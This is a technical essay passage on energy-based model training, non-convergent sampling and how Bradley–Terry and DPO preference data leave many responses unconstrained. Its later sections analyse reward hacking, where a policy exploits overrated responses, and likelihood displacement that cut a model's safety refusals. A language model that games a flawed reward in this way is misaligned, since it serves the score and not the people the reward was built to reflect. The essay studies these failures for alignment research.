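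Persistent chains, the smallest change to contrastive divergence, keep running between updates instead of restarting at the data each time. Tieleman used them in the 2008 paper *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, though Laurent Younes had described the same idea in 1998. If the weights change slowly, the old samples remain nearly correct for the new model, and the chains can travel a long way during training. Tieleman's version outperformed contrastive divergence and pseudolikelihood at the same speed. In the three-state example, a persistent chain would eventually cross B into C, and each update would raise C's energy while the chain stayed there.

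Training with persistent chains fails when the weights change faster than the chains can move. *Confronting the Partition Function* describes a model of handwritten digits whose chains all produce sevens at one update. Training then raises the energy of sevens so sharply that the chains all produce nines at the next. The textbook gives no formal test for whether the chains are keeping up, because none was known when it was written. It also warns that samples from persistent chains can make a model look better than it is, because several recent versions of the weights have shaped them. The proper check is to draw samples from a new chain started at a random point.

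Noise-contrastive estimation needs no chain. It trains a classifier to separate data from samples of a fixed noise distribution p_n, with ν noise samples for each data point, and recovers the energy from the classifier. At a point where there are no data, the weight of the negative samples is

ν·p_n(x)·p(x)/(p(x) + ν·p_n(x)),

which can never exceed ν·p_n(x), however large the model's error. Take ν = 1 and suppose that the method has the correct Z, which it learns as an extra parameter. If the noise falls equally on A, B and C, the first update raises C's energy by 0.24. If it falls on C once in a thousand draws, the update is 0.001.

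Uniform noise works with three states but not with images, because images almost never look like random pixels. Dai and Du advise choosing noise close to the data, because a classifier can reject obvious noise without learning much about the data. But such noise rarely falls far from the data, so it can miss spurious regions there. Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, drew noise from frozen copies of the model and replaced the copies during training. Replacing them more often gave better images. This method can in principle find the model's own errors, but drawing the noise requires a Markov chain again.

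Score matching avoids both chains and noise samples by fitting the slope of the log-probability, which doesn't depend on Z. Dai and Du show that it is the limit of contrastive divergence with one step of Langevin dynamics (a sampler that moves downhill in energy and adds random noise) as the step size shrinks to zero. The method therefore fits slopes at the data and doesn't directly constrain a separate low-energy region elsewhere. One variant adds noise to the data first, which covers more of the surrounding space, and training at several noise levels led to modern diffusion models. Standard score matching requires continuous data. The corresponding method for discrete data is also local, because it compares points that differ in one variable.

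### Training a sampler to find the errors

Of these options, only a learned sampler is trained to match the model's current distribution. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples and is trained to minimise KL(q ‖ p), the divergence of its output distribution q from the model distribution p. This objective favours low energy and high entropy, a measure of how spread out the samples are. Dai and Du note that without the entropy term, the generator would collapse onto the point of lowest energy.

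In the three-state example, a generator that always produced A would start with a divergence of 2.13 nats, and one that always produced C would start at 0.13. Training therefore pushes the generator towards C, and C's energy rises. This pressure weakens as C's share falls. Once the share is down to 29%, a generator that always produces A has a divergence of only 0.36 nats. The best generator would still include C, but an imperfect one loses little by omitting it. If it produces only A, its samples match the data exactly, the two parts of the gradient cancel, and C keeps its 29%.

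Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) tested a remedy of this kind in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*. The entropy of a generator's output is hard to calculate, so they trained another network to estimate how much information each output carries about the random numbers that produced it. They also added a penalty that kept the energy nearly flat at the data points, which made training more stable.

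They first trained the model on three two-dimensional datasets, a spiral and two arrangements of clusters, and plotted the learned densities. The plots showed no spurious regions. This is a direct test because a plot can cover the whole space in two dimensions, but a generator can also easily explore all of that space.

Kumar and colleagues next tested for the opposite fault, in which a generator omits part of the data. They built images from three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 combinations, and their generator produced all of them. WGAN-GP, a standard image generator trained against a competing network, produced 959. With four digits, their generator produced all 10,000 combinations and WGAN-GP produced 9,538. These results show that the entropy term kept the samples varied, but not whether the energy function also gives low energy to images that are not digits.

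In anomaly detection on a benchmark of network intrusions, the model scored 0.944 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.740 for an earlier energy-based model. That result doesn't rule out spurious low-energy regions either, because the detector used the steepness of the energy rather than its level, and the energy is also flat at the bottom of a spurious valley. The anomalies also came from a fixed dataset rather than from a search for the model's errors.

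In the paper's appendix, Kumar and colleagues ran two kinds of Markov chain on the trained image model. Chains that changed the pixels directly mixed poorly and ended up in spurious regions. Chains that varied only the random numbers fed to the generator changed recognisable features of the image and did not produce spurious samples. On small photographs, the second kind also raised the Inception score, which measures how recognisable and varied images are, from 6.49 to 7.31, above WGAN-GP's 6.81.

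The pixel chains show that the energy function still had spurious modes, even though the paper concludes that the method is robust to them. The generator produced good images because it rarely entered those regions, but a search that moved directly through pixels could still end up in them.

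## What happens when the training sampler does not converge

A short Markov chain can hide spurious low-energy regions, as can a generator that stays out of them. If developers train an energy-based model with chains of a fixed length and then sample with chains of the same length, the samples can look right even when the energy is wrong. Training has shaped the path of the short chain, but not the distribution it would reach if it kept running.

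### A correct output from a wrong energy

*Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, a and b, that should be equally likely. A Metropolis–Hastings chain starts at a and proposes switching states with probability 3/4 at each step. Under the correct energy, which is the same for both states, the chain accepts every proposal, so after one step it is at b 75% of the time. Raising the energy of b by ln 1.5 makes the chain accept only two thirds of the proposed moves from a to b, which gives an exact 50–50 split after one step. But a second step lowers the probability of b to 37.5%, and over a long run it settles at 40%.

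Maximum-likelihood training with this one-step chain would settle on the wrong energy. Under the correct energy, b makes up 75% of the negative samples but only half of the data, so training raises b's energy until the two shares match and the gradient is zero. This happens even though the sampler visits both states, whereas in the earlier three-state example it never reached the state with the error.

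### Short and long runs on images

Nijkamp and colleagues found the same effect in convolutional networks that take an image and output its energy. They drew negative samples with Langevin dynamics and tracked the energy gap

d = (mean energy of the data) − (mean energy of the negative samples).

When d is negative, the data already have lower energy than the samples, and the update widens that gap, whereas a positive d leads to an update that narrows it. Widening the gap tends to make the energy steeper, so the next chains descend further and return samples with lower energy, which pushes d back up. Narrowing the gap flattens the energy. This alternation keeps training stable, and d stays close to zero after a few updates.

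Perfect learning with exact sampling would give d = 0, but chains that stop far from convergence can give the same value. One therefore cannot tell from the gap d whether the sampler has converged, even though training computes d as its loss.

In the paper's short-run method, every chain starts from random pixels at each update and takes 100 steps without noise, so it moves downhill in energy. The trained models turned random pixels into realistic and varied digits, flowers, faces and small photographs. Much longer chains, started at real flower photographs, drifted to oversaturated images with far lower energy.

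During training, the network adjusts the slope of its energy function until the average distance a chain moves per step, multiplied by the number of steps, matches the average distance between a random image and a training image. If training uses 200 steps instead of 100, the network learns a slope about half as steep, so the chain stops in much the same place and is no closer to convergence. Because the chains don't reach the regions further downhill, the training gradient doesn't correct the energies there.

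Convergent training required random noise of the right size at every step and far more sampling, about 20,000 steps per update when starting from random pixels. Nijkamp and colleagues reduced this to 500 with persistent chains, keeping a bank of 10,000 images and advancing 100 of them at a time. They also replaced the Adam optimiser, which seemed to interfere, with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. Long sampling runs on the resulting models still produced realistic images.

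Two-dimensional test problems allowed a direct comparison with the true density. After short-run training, the negative samples matched the true density, but the learned density was much too concentrated. After convergent training, the learned density was close to the true one.

The image results are less complete. Nijkamp and colleagues treated long chains from data or persistent starts as approximate samples from the final distribution, even where the chains could not cross from one low-energy region to another. Their realistic long-run images are good evidence about the regions around the data, but they don't rule out a separate spurious region behind a high energy barrier.

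### Long runs on a GAN critic

Nijkamp and colleagues also ran long chains on networks that other researchers had trained, and all of them produced unrealistic images. One was the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, the network that learns to score real images above the generator's. The critic is not trained to make its exponentiated score a probability, and the paper includes it only for reference. Chains run with its score as the negative energy ended at images that looked nothing like the flower photographs it was trained on.

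Of the networks in the paper, the critic is the most like a reward model. Both learn to score one group of examples above another, with no partition function in the loss. The critic also gets new negative samples as its generator changes in response to its scores, an advantage that a reward model trained once on fixed pairs lacks. If the critic still gives high scores to unrealistic images, it would be unsurprising if a reward model did the same with text.

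This is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss reward models. The evidence is a small set of pictures from one critic, with no measurements. The chains also had no equivalent of the KL penalty, which might keep a language model away from the corresponding text.

### Longer training, slower sampling

A restricted Boltzmann machine is simple enough for researchers to measure how far its sampler is from convergence. It has one layer of binary units for the data and another of hidden binary units, with connections only between the layers. The sampler redraws each layer in turn. The mixing time is the number of steps the sampler needs before its state is nearly independent of its starting point.

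Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines on handwritten digits. At every update they started new chains from random states and ran them for k steps, with k between 10 and 10,000. They saved copies of each model over about 200,000 updates. They then ran the saved models from random states to generate images, and used several statistical measures to compare the images produced after different numbers of steps with the data.

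The mixing time grew as training progressed. The effects of incomplete sampling appeared after about 1,000 updates with k = 10, and after about 100,000 with k = 10,000. Before that point, sample quality levelled off as generation runs got longer. Afterwards, it peaked at about k steps and then declined. The same pattern appeared in all nine datasets, most of them images and one of human genomes. A sampler that converges early in training may therefore stop converging later, even with the same settings.

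For example, the model trained with k = 10 produced all ten digits in roughly the right proportions after 10 steps, but too many ones after much longer runs. This is a milder failure than the oversaturated flowers, since the images were still digits.

The average log-probability the model assigned to the generated images reached that of the real data after about k steps and then kept rising, while the independent quality measures got worse. This resembles overoptimisation, although Decelle and colleagues were not studying rewards and their chains changed only the samples, not a policy.

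The likelihood of the real data was also a poor guide to which training method worked best. Contrastive divergence with 10 steps gave a high likelihood, but the model could not generate a recognisable digit from a random start. Training with 10-step chains from random starts gave a low likelihood but good digits. Persistent chains with 10 steps per update gave a high likelihood, but the model needed very long runs to produce digits. Its digits were as good as those from the 10-step random-start model only when training used about 1,000 steps per update.

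### Why the samples match at one chain length

Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* why the short chain produces good samples. Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, and training adjusts the weights. The gradient is zero when each feature has the same average over the negative samples as over the data. Since the short chain generates the negative samples, its output then matches the data's feature averages, whatever distribution the chain would eventually reach. Many distributions share those averages, and maximum likelihood with exact sampling would pick the one with the highest entropy.

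The paper calls the short chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and proposes keeping it as an image generator while discarding the energy function. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) takes the stricter view that models trained this way are not true energy-based models of the data.

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, turned the explanation into a theorem. For a finite number of states and a standard reversible sampler, the distribution after sampling time k is

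p_k = p_θ + Σ c_i·e^(−k·λ_i)·u_i.

Here p_θ is the model's long-run distribution. Each term in the sum is a trace of the starting distribution, with a shape u_i, an initial size c_i and a decay rate λ_i. Training makes averages under p_k, traces included, match the data. If the samples later come from a chain with a different length, starting distribution or update rule, the traces change and the averages generally no longer match. An infinitely long chain has no traces left, so its averages don't match either unless the training chain's length k was well above the mixing time.

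The theorem assumes that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. A second theorem covers unfinished training. It shows that once the remaining gradient is small, the best sampling time for each average moves towards k. Both theorems concern averages of the energy's derivatives with respect to the weights, and these averages do not determine the whole distribution.

In the Gaussian case, the learned energy has an exact solution. Take one-dimensional data with mean 0 and variance 1, an energy of Jx²/2, and Langevin chains that start from noise with variance 4. The samples at time k have variance

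4·e^(−2Jk) + (1 − e^(−2Jk))/J,

and training chooses J to make this equal to 1. The correct value is J = 1.

| Sampling time k in training | Learned J | Variance at time k | Variance at time 2k | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 7.48 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A short chain has little time to get from wide noise to the data, so training makes the energy too steep, and a longer run then moves too far inward. At k = 0.1, the average energy is 3.74 for the data and 0.50 for the long-run samples, an error in the same direction as in the flower images. With 1,000 independent dimensions of this kind, nearly all the data lie about 32 units from the centre, while long-run samples lie about 12 units from it, in a spurious low-energy region with practically no data.

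The error can also be in the opposite direction. If every chain starts at zero and k = 1, training gives J = 0.80 and a long-run variance of about 1.25, which is too large. If k is below 0.5, training diverges, because even on a flat energy the noise does not have time to spread the samples as widely as the data. Incomplete sampling makes the energy wrong in these cases, but whether unfamiliar points receive too little energy depends on where the chains start.

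Agoritsas and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Boltzmann machine with 49 binary units, using data from a model with known connection strengths. After training with 5-step chains, the samples were most accurate at 5 steps. Models trained with one-step chains produced samples as good as those from models trained with 50-step chains, but recovered the true connections very poorly. A convolutional network trained with 150 steps on small colour photographs also produced its best images at 150 steps.

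Ordinary reward-model training uses no sampler, so it cannot introduce this fault. A short optimisation run may still hide errors the reward model already has.

### Making the chains converge

More sampling steps can be enough to train a good restricted Boltzmann machine on ordinary image datasets. *Fast Training and Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Béreux, Decelle and colleagues, 2024) addresses data that form distinct clusters, such as human genomes or images of the digits 0 and 1. Mixing slows sharply when the model begins to represent a new cluster, much as a magnet responds slowly near the temperature at which it becomes magnetic. Persistent chains often fail on such data because they no longer hold the right share of samples in each cluster.

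Béreux and colleagues first fit a simpler model to the main directions of variation in the data. This fit has a single optimum, and sampling from the fitted model needs no Markov chain, so training skips the first slowdowns. To sample from the finished model, they run chains on copies saved at different stages of training and exchange samples between neighbouring copies. A sample stuck in one cluster of the final model can pass back to an early copy, move freely there, and return in another cluster. The method captured clusters that standard training lost and sampled faster than earlier techniques. But it depends on the simple structure of these machines, and the largest images had only 32 by 32 pixels.

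*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (Süleymanoğlu, 2026) proposes raising the sampling temperature whenever the units change state less often than usual. It proves that at a fixed temperature, a restricted Boltzmann machine's sampler freezes if the inputs to its units grow without limit. It does not prove that ordinary training causes such growth, and the experiments used only handwritten digits.

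Sampling problems also occur outside image generation. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), a particle physics paper, describes a training failure in which the energies of both the data and the negative samples diverged, and the negative samples ended up at the edges of the allowed space.

### Training for a fixed number of steps

Other researchers accept that the chain will stop early, and they optimise its output directly. Banerjee and colleagues keep the starting distribution and the proposals fixed and learn only the energy that decides which proposals to accept. They tested this on models with six or eight binary units, which have at most 256 states, so they could calculate every probability exactly.

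At 4, 8 and 16 steps, the learned energy gave more accurate samples than the true energy in all 36 combinations of target and run length, judged by the median over training runs. On a set of new targets at 16 steps, the median error was 0.240 with the true energy and 0.069 with the learned one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Beyond 64 steps, the learned energies did worse than the true one.

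In the same experiment, Banerjee and colleagues also tested multiplying the true energy by a constant, with no other changes. The best multiplier had a median of 9.0 for chains of 4 steps, 2.0 for 8 steps and 1.2 for 16 steps, so shorter chains needed a steeper energy, as in the Gaussian example. Good samples from a short chain are therefore poor evidence that an energy is correct, because the correct energy may give worse samples than an exaggerated one if the chain is short enough.

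Banerjee and colleagues adjusted two coefficients of an existing model and reduced the distance between its output and real molecules by 3.7% to 10.5% on a standard chemical measure. The share of chemically valid molecules improved less consistently, rising by 5.4 percentage points at 125 steps but falling by 0.8 points at 250.

*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) describes the largest test on images. Its 609-million-parameter model assigns energies to compressed versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled images. Each training update used 40 Langevin steps, starting either from noise or from stored results of earlier chains. Image quality was measured by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Generation worked best at about 60 steps,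 with a score of 3.82. A diffusion model of similar size scored 9.62 without guidance.

As the runs lengthened to 120 steps, individual images became sharper and more typical of their class, but the Fréchet distance worsened because the samples became less varied. The decline after a moderate number of steps fits the earlier results. The best length exceeds 40 steps, but the theorem by Agoritsas and colleagues covers chains that restart at every update, whereas this model's stored samples had already run for longer. A run of 120 steps is also too short to show where the chain would settle.

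Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model gives unfamiliar images higher energy. Across four other photograph collections, an unfamiliar image had higher energy than an ImageNet image in 72% of random pairs on average. The figure was 90% for photographs of plants and animals but only 64% for each of the two collections of scenes, so the model gave the unfamiliar scene lower energy in about a third of those pairs. These were ordinary photographs, and a search for the lowest-energy images could find larger errors.

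## Which responses preference data leaves unconstrained

A reward model's loss includes only the responses in the labelled pairs, so the score of any other response depends on how updates made for the labelled responses affect it.

### The Bradley–Terry gradient

For one labelled pair, let p = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) be the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

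∂L/∂θ = −(1 − p)·[∂r(x,y_w)/∂θ − ∂r(x,y_l)/∂θ].

A step against this gradient raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor 1 − p scales the step, and it is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.27 when the chosen response leads by one point and 0.05 when it leads by three.

Preference training uses the rejected response as its negative sample. This response comes from a dataset that developers collected beforehand, whereas maximum likelihood training draws its negative samples from the model itself. So the gradient has no term for the responses that the future policy will favour.

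If every response had its own separate score, the score of an unseen response would never move. In a network the responses share weights, so a step of size η on one pair also changes the score of any other response y, by approximately

Δr(x,y) ≈ η·(1 − p)·(∂r(x,y)/∂θ)·[∂r(x,y_w)/∂θ − ∂r(x,y_l)/∂θ],

where the last product is a dot product. The score of y rises if its gradient points in the direction that leads from the rejected response to the chosen one.

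Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and length, with both weights starting at zero. The chosen response has features (1, 2) and the rejected one (0, 1). One gradient step of size one sets both weights to 0.5, so the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. An unseen response that is wrong and very long, with features (0, 10), now scores 5. If the chosen response had instead been the shorter one, with features (1, 1) against (0, 2), the weights would be 0.5 and −0.5 and the unseen response would score −5. The model ranks its training pair correctly in both cases, but whether it overrates or underrates the unseen response depends on which response in the pair happened to be longer.

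### Contrastive estimation with one negative

The closest method for training energy-based models is ranking noise-contrastive estimation, in which the model must pick out one data point from among K noise samples. Dai and Du show that its gradient is the maximum-likelihood gradient with reweighted noise standing in for the model's own samples. With a single noise sample the loss becomes

−ln σ(s(y_data) − s(y_noise)), where s(y) = −E(y) − ln p_n(y)

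and p_n is the noise distribution. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with s in place of r. Dai and Du make the comparison for DPO, and the same algebra covers a separate reward model.

Preference training matches noise-contrastive estimation only in form. In noise-contrastive estimation, the two samples come from different distributions, and the designer can make the noise broad enough to cover regions without data. In preference training, developers usually draw both responses in a pair from the same language model or from similar ones, and only the label distinguishes them. The data therefore contains few or no positive or negative examples of the kinds of response those models rarely write.

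Ranking noise-contrastive estimation recovers the density of the data, whereas Bradley–Terry training estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another, so a high score for a response unlike the data is not in itself an error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model need only put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for best-of-N sampling, but the KL-regularised optimum also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

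Reward modelling also differs from noise-contrastive estimation in the number and timing of its negative samples. Noise-contrastive estimation approaches maximum likelihood as K, the number of noise samples per data point, grows, and a designer can refresh the noise as the model changes. A reward model typically gets one negative per positive, and developers usually freeze it before the policy starts to optimise against it. The policy's outputs would be the natural negative samples, but the reward model can't be trained on them unless developers label them and retrain it.

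The term "energy-based reward model" can also refer to a model that defines an energy over the possible reward values of a given response, as in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025). This lets the model represent a range of human preferences. Its partition function is computed over rewards, not responses, so it provides no negative samples from the responses that preference data leaves unconstrained.

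### How much 100,000 pairs cover

A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 responses. Suppose these are drawn independently from π_ref, and that π_ref gives some set of responses a probability of one in a million, averaged over prompts. The dataset would then contain an average of 0.2 responses from that set, and the probability that it contains none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^200,000, or about 82%.

| Probability of the region under π_ref | Expected responses in the data | Chance that the data miss it |
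|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.02 | 98% |

It would take about 1.5 million pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one response from the one-in-a-million region. There may also be many such regions. If there are 1,000, they together make up only 0.1% of what π_ref writes, and the data miss about 819 of them. The scores in those missed regions depend on generalisation, and most may be reasonable or too low. But if one missed region in a hundred has a badly inflated score, that leaves about eight, and the factor exp(r/β) can make even a very rare region common under the optimal policy.

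A response that appears in the data only once is not much better constrained, because a single label compares it with just one other response to the same prompt. If labellers preferred A to B and C to D, their choices don't show whether A is better than C, so the model's ranking of A and C again depends on how it generalises.

Even when a chain of comparisons links two responses, their relative scores can be poorly constrained. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons of i with k and of k with j. One model gives i a 99.99% chance of beating k and the other gives it 98.01%, while both give k a 2% chance of beating j. If i did beat k, the losses on that pair are 0.0001 and 0.02, so the two models fit it almost equally well. But the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the odds from these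 two pairs to predict the untrained pair, so the first model gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j, while the second gives it 50.1%.

When labellers nearly always agree on which of two responses is better, the data fix the order of the responses but only loosely fix the gap between their scores. Response i leads k by 9.2 points in one model and 3.9 in the other. The factor 1 − p is close to zero for both models, so it hardly corrects the size of the lead. At β = 1, the difference between the two leads changes the optimal policy's odds of producing i rather than k by a factor of about 200.

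### Few samples and unlucky labels

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) analyses what happens when a response appears in the data only a few times. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a response whose true reward is one point lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of their comparisons. These wins average out over many comparisons, but if the response is compared only once, the data may contain only its win.

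They describe two kinds of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that is rare in the preference data is preferred by chance, so training raises its probability. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data is rejected by chance, so training lowers its probability even though the initial model favoured it.

The proofs use problems with three possible responses, true rewards between 0 and 1, and a policy with one bounded parameter per response. For Type I, DPO and several of its variants can end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy in expected true reward, even though the data cover the best response well. This happens with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), about 10%. For Type II, the shortfall exceeds 0.1 with at least the same probability, even though the initial policy was already the best available. For DPO, both results hold at every positive β.

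A larger KL penalty doesn't solve the problem because it measures distance from the initial model, π_ref, not from the data. In the paper's illustration of Type I, π_ref is equally likely to give any of the three responses, so the overrated one is rare only in the dataset. This can happen when developers reuse preference pairs whose responses came from other models. The coverage arithmetic above would then overstate coverage, since the data could miss a response that π_ref produces often. Rashidinejad and Tian note that earlier guarantees for one DPO variant assumed that the pairs came from the initial model.

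The theory is only partly about gaps in the data. The errors it describes come from misleading labels on responses in the data, whereas a spurious low-energy region can persist because no negative sample ever reached it. Rashidinejad and Tian criticise an earlier argument against DPO because it lets training change the parameters of responses with no samples, which gradient descent would not do in a model with separate parameters for each response. More labels on the response in question would correct either kind of error.

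Type II also shows that underrating a response is not always harmless. The policy loses little by avoiding a response it would rarely have written, but it can lose a lot if the underrated response was one of its usual good answers.

To counter both types, Rashidinejad and Tian change the training objective and gradually adjust labels that the data support poorly. Their method beat DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The score does not measure how much of the gain came from reduced reward hacking.

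### Different policies with the same DPO loss

In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the Bradley–Terry fit has no unique solution if the data never sample even one possible response. With a separate reward model, adding any number to that response's score leaves the loss unchanged. DPO computes the scores from the policy itself, so the same freedom lets probability move to the unseen response.

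Suppose π_ref gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the only label says that A is better than B. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so at β = 0.1 the following two policies have the same loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.585 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 3.80 |

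DPO's β comes from the KL penalty, but here the loss does not penalise a tenfold increase in KL.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) conclude from a similar example that DPO is more prone to this problem than reinforcement learning with PPO. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached this way. In their counterexample, C has a reference probability of exactly zero. PPO's optimal policy therefore never produces C, but a policy that produces it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss.

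The proof depends on that zero probability, but a language model's output layer gives every response at least a tiny probability. Without the zero, the two sets of policies are the same, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and a separate reward model with the same scores would fit the labels equally well. PPO could therefore produce the second policy in the table just as DPO could, if the reward model overrated C. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes the result even for the original case, proving that DPO's learning process keeps a response at zero probability if it starts there.

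Experiments give better evidence of which solution training picks. Xu and colleagues built a small problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, and trained on preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit the explicit KL penalty, which PPO applies to the policy's own samples, and *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* gives the same explanation. The penalty was strong enough in this case to contain the reward model's errors.

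Xu and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to prefer safe answers. The model had learned to follow instructions using one dataset, and the preference pairs came from another. After DPO, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before applying DPO. The improvement fits the idea that DPO does worse when the pairs are unlike the model's own outputs, although the extra fine-tuning also taught safe behaviour directly. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning.

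The result on programming contests was more extreme. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. The model had solved 15.2% of the test problems before this training, but after one pass through the data it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. These fragments presumably resemble neither the correct nor the incorrect programs, so DPO seems to have moved probability to responses outside the training pairs. PPO reached 22.4%, but its reward came from running the programs on test cases, so the comparison does not show that a learned reward model would have avoided the failure.

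### Where the probability goes

DPO only has to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and it can do so while both become less likely, in which case some other response must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces this shift and calls the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this fall also occurs on test pairs outside the training data.

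In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues used one prompt and one-word answers. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small language model, to answer "No" and then used DPO to make it prefer "No" to "Never". In the worst stretch of training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability, although no preference label had compared it with another answer.

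Their explanation has the same form as the formula for Δr above. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of its internal state with a vector for that word. Training on the pair moves the state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which raises the score of every word whose vector points that way. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, so the difference is +1. Moving the state by +1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

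The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar in the model's internal representation prevented the drop. This is stronger evidence than the contest result because the researchers identified a cause and tested it by removing it.

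The preference pairs themselves cause these errors by raising the score of an unseen response, and one can partly predict the direction of that change from the pairs. The unseen response can be an ordinary answer, such as "Yes". When an energy-based model's sampler misses a region, the faulty energy there may instead be left over from an earlier stage of training.

It is unclear how far these results apply to separate reward models. DPO and reward-model training use the same loss, and the Δr formula holds for both. But a DPO policy's scores, unlike a reward model's, are log-probabilities that must be consistent with a distribution over all responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that DPO's implicit reward does worse than a separate reward model on data unlike the training pairs. DPO's errors may therefore be worse than those of a separate reward model.

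### An energy-based preference model

Hong and colleagues apply a remedy from energy-based modelling directly to preferences. They model the probability that people prefer a response to every other possible response, rather than to a single alternative, and set it proportional to exp(r(x,y)). All responses to a prompt therefore share a partition function. They prove that the best fit is then unique and gives the optimal policy of the RLHF objective. They assume that people would only choose from a finite set of responses, and that all others have a reward of minus infinity.

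The theorem concerns a fit to the full distribution of human choices. With a finite dataset and a separate score for each response, maximum likelihood would assign zero probability to every response that people never chose in the data. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, does not constrain the scores of unseen responses. Assigning zero probability to unseen responses would remove spurious high scores, but it would also penalise good responses that nobody had sampled. In a network, generalisation weakens both effects.

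Hong and colleagues approximate the partition function with a few negative samples. Their method, energy preference alignment (EPA), compares each chosen response with the rejected one and with responses to other prompts in the same batch. These mismatched responses need no human labels, since almost nobody would prefer them. Under DPO, the mismatched responses had implicit rewards not much lower than those of the rejected responses, although their true rewards must be much lower. Without the mismatched responses, EPA's loss on pairs is the same as DPO's.

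The model is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades.

| Rejected responses per chosen one | Mismatched responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 8.16% | 6.44 |
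| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43% | 7.55 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37% | 6.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14% | 7.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.20% | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63% | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.30% | 7.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54% | 7.19 |

Mismatched responses were nearly useless alone but often helped when combined with rejected ones. However, combining six mismatched responses with one rejected response gave a lower win rate than DPO, and the setting with the highest win rate scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench.

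Comparing EPA and DPO across values of β from 0.01 to 0.5 gives more direct evidence about overoptimisation. The two methods earned similar GPT-4 scores when the policy stayed close to π_ref, but EPA generally did better at high KL. DPO's performance also fell quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked after the second and then declined more slowly. One would expect this pattern if the extra negatives had removed some spurious high-reward responses, although Hong and colleagues did not examine which responses changed.

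The extra negatives are also easy to tell apart from good responses, because a mismatched response is usually fluent text on the wrong subject. Such negatives would not have covered the garbled summaries that ended in "pls halp".

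## When a wrongly scored region takes over the policy

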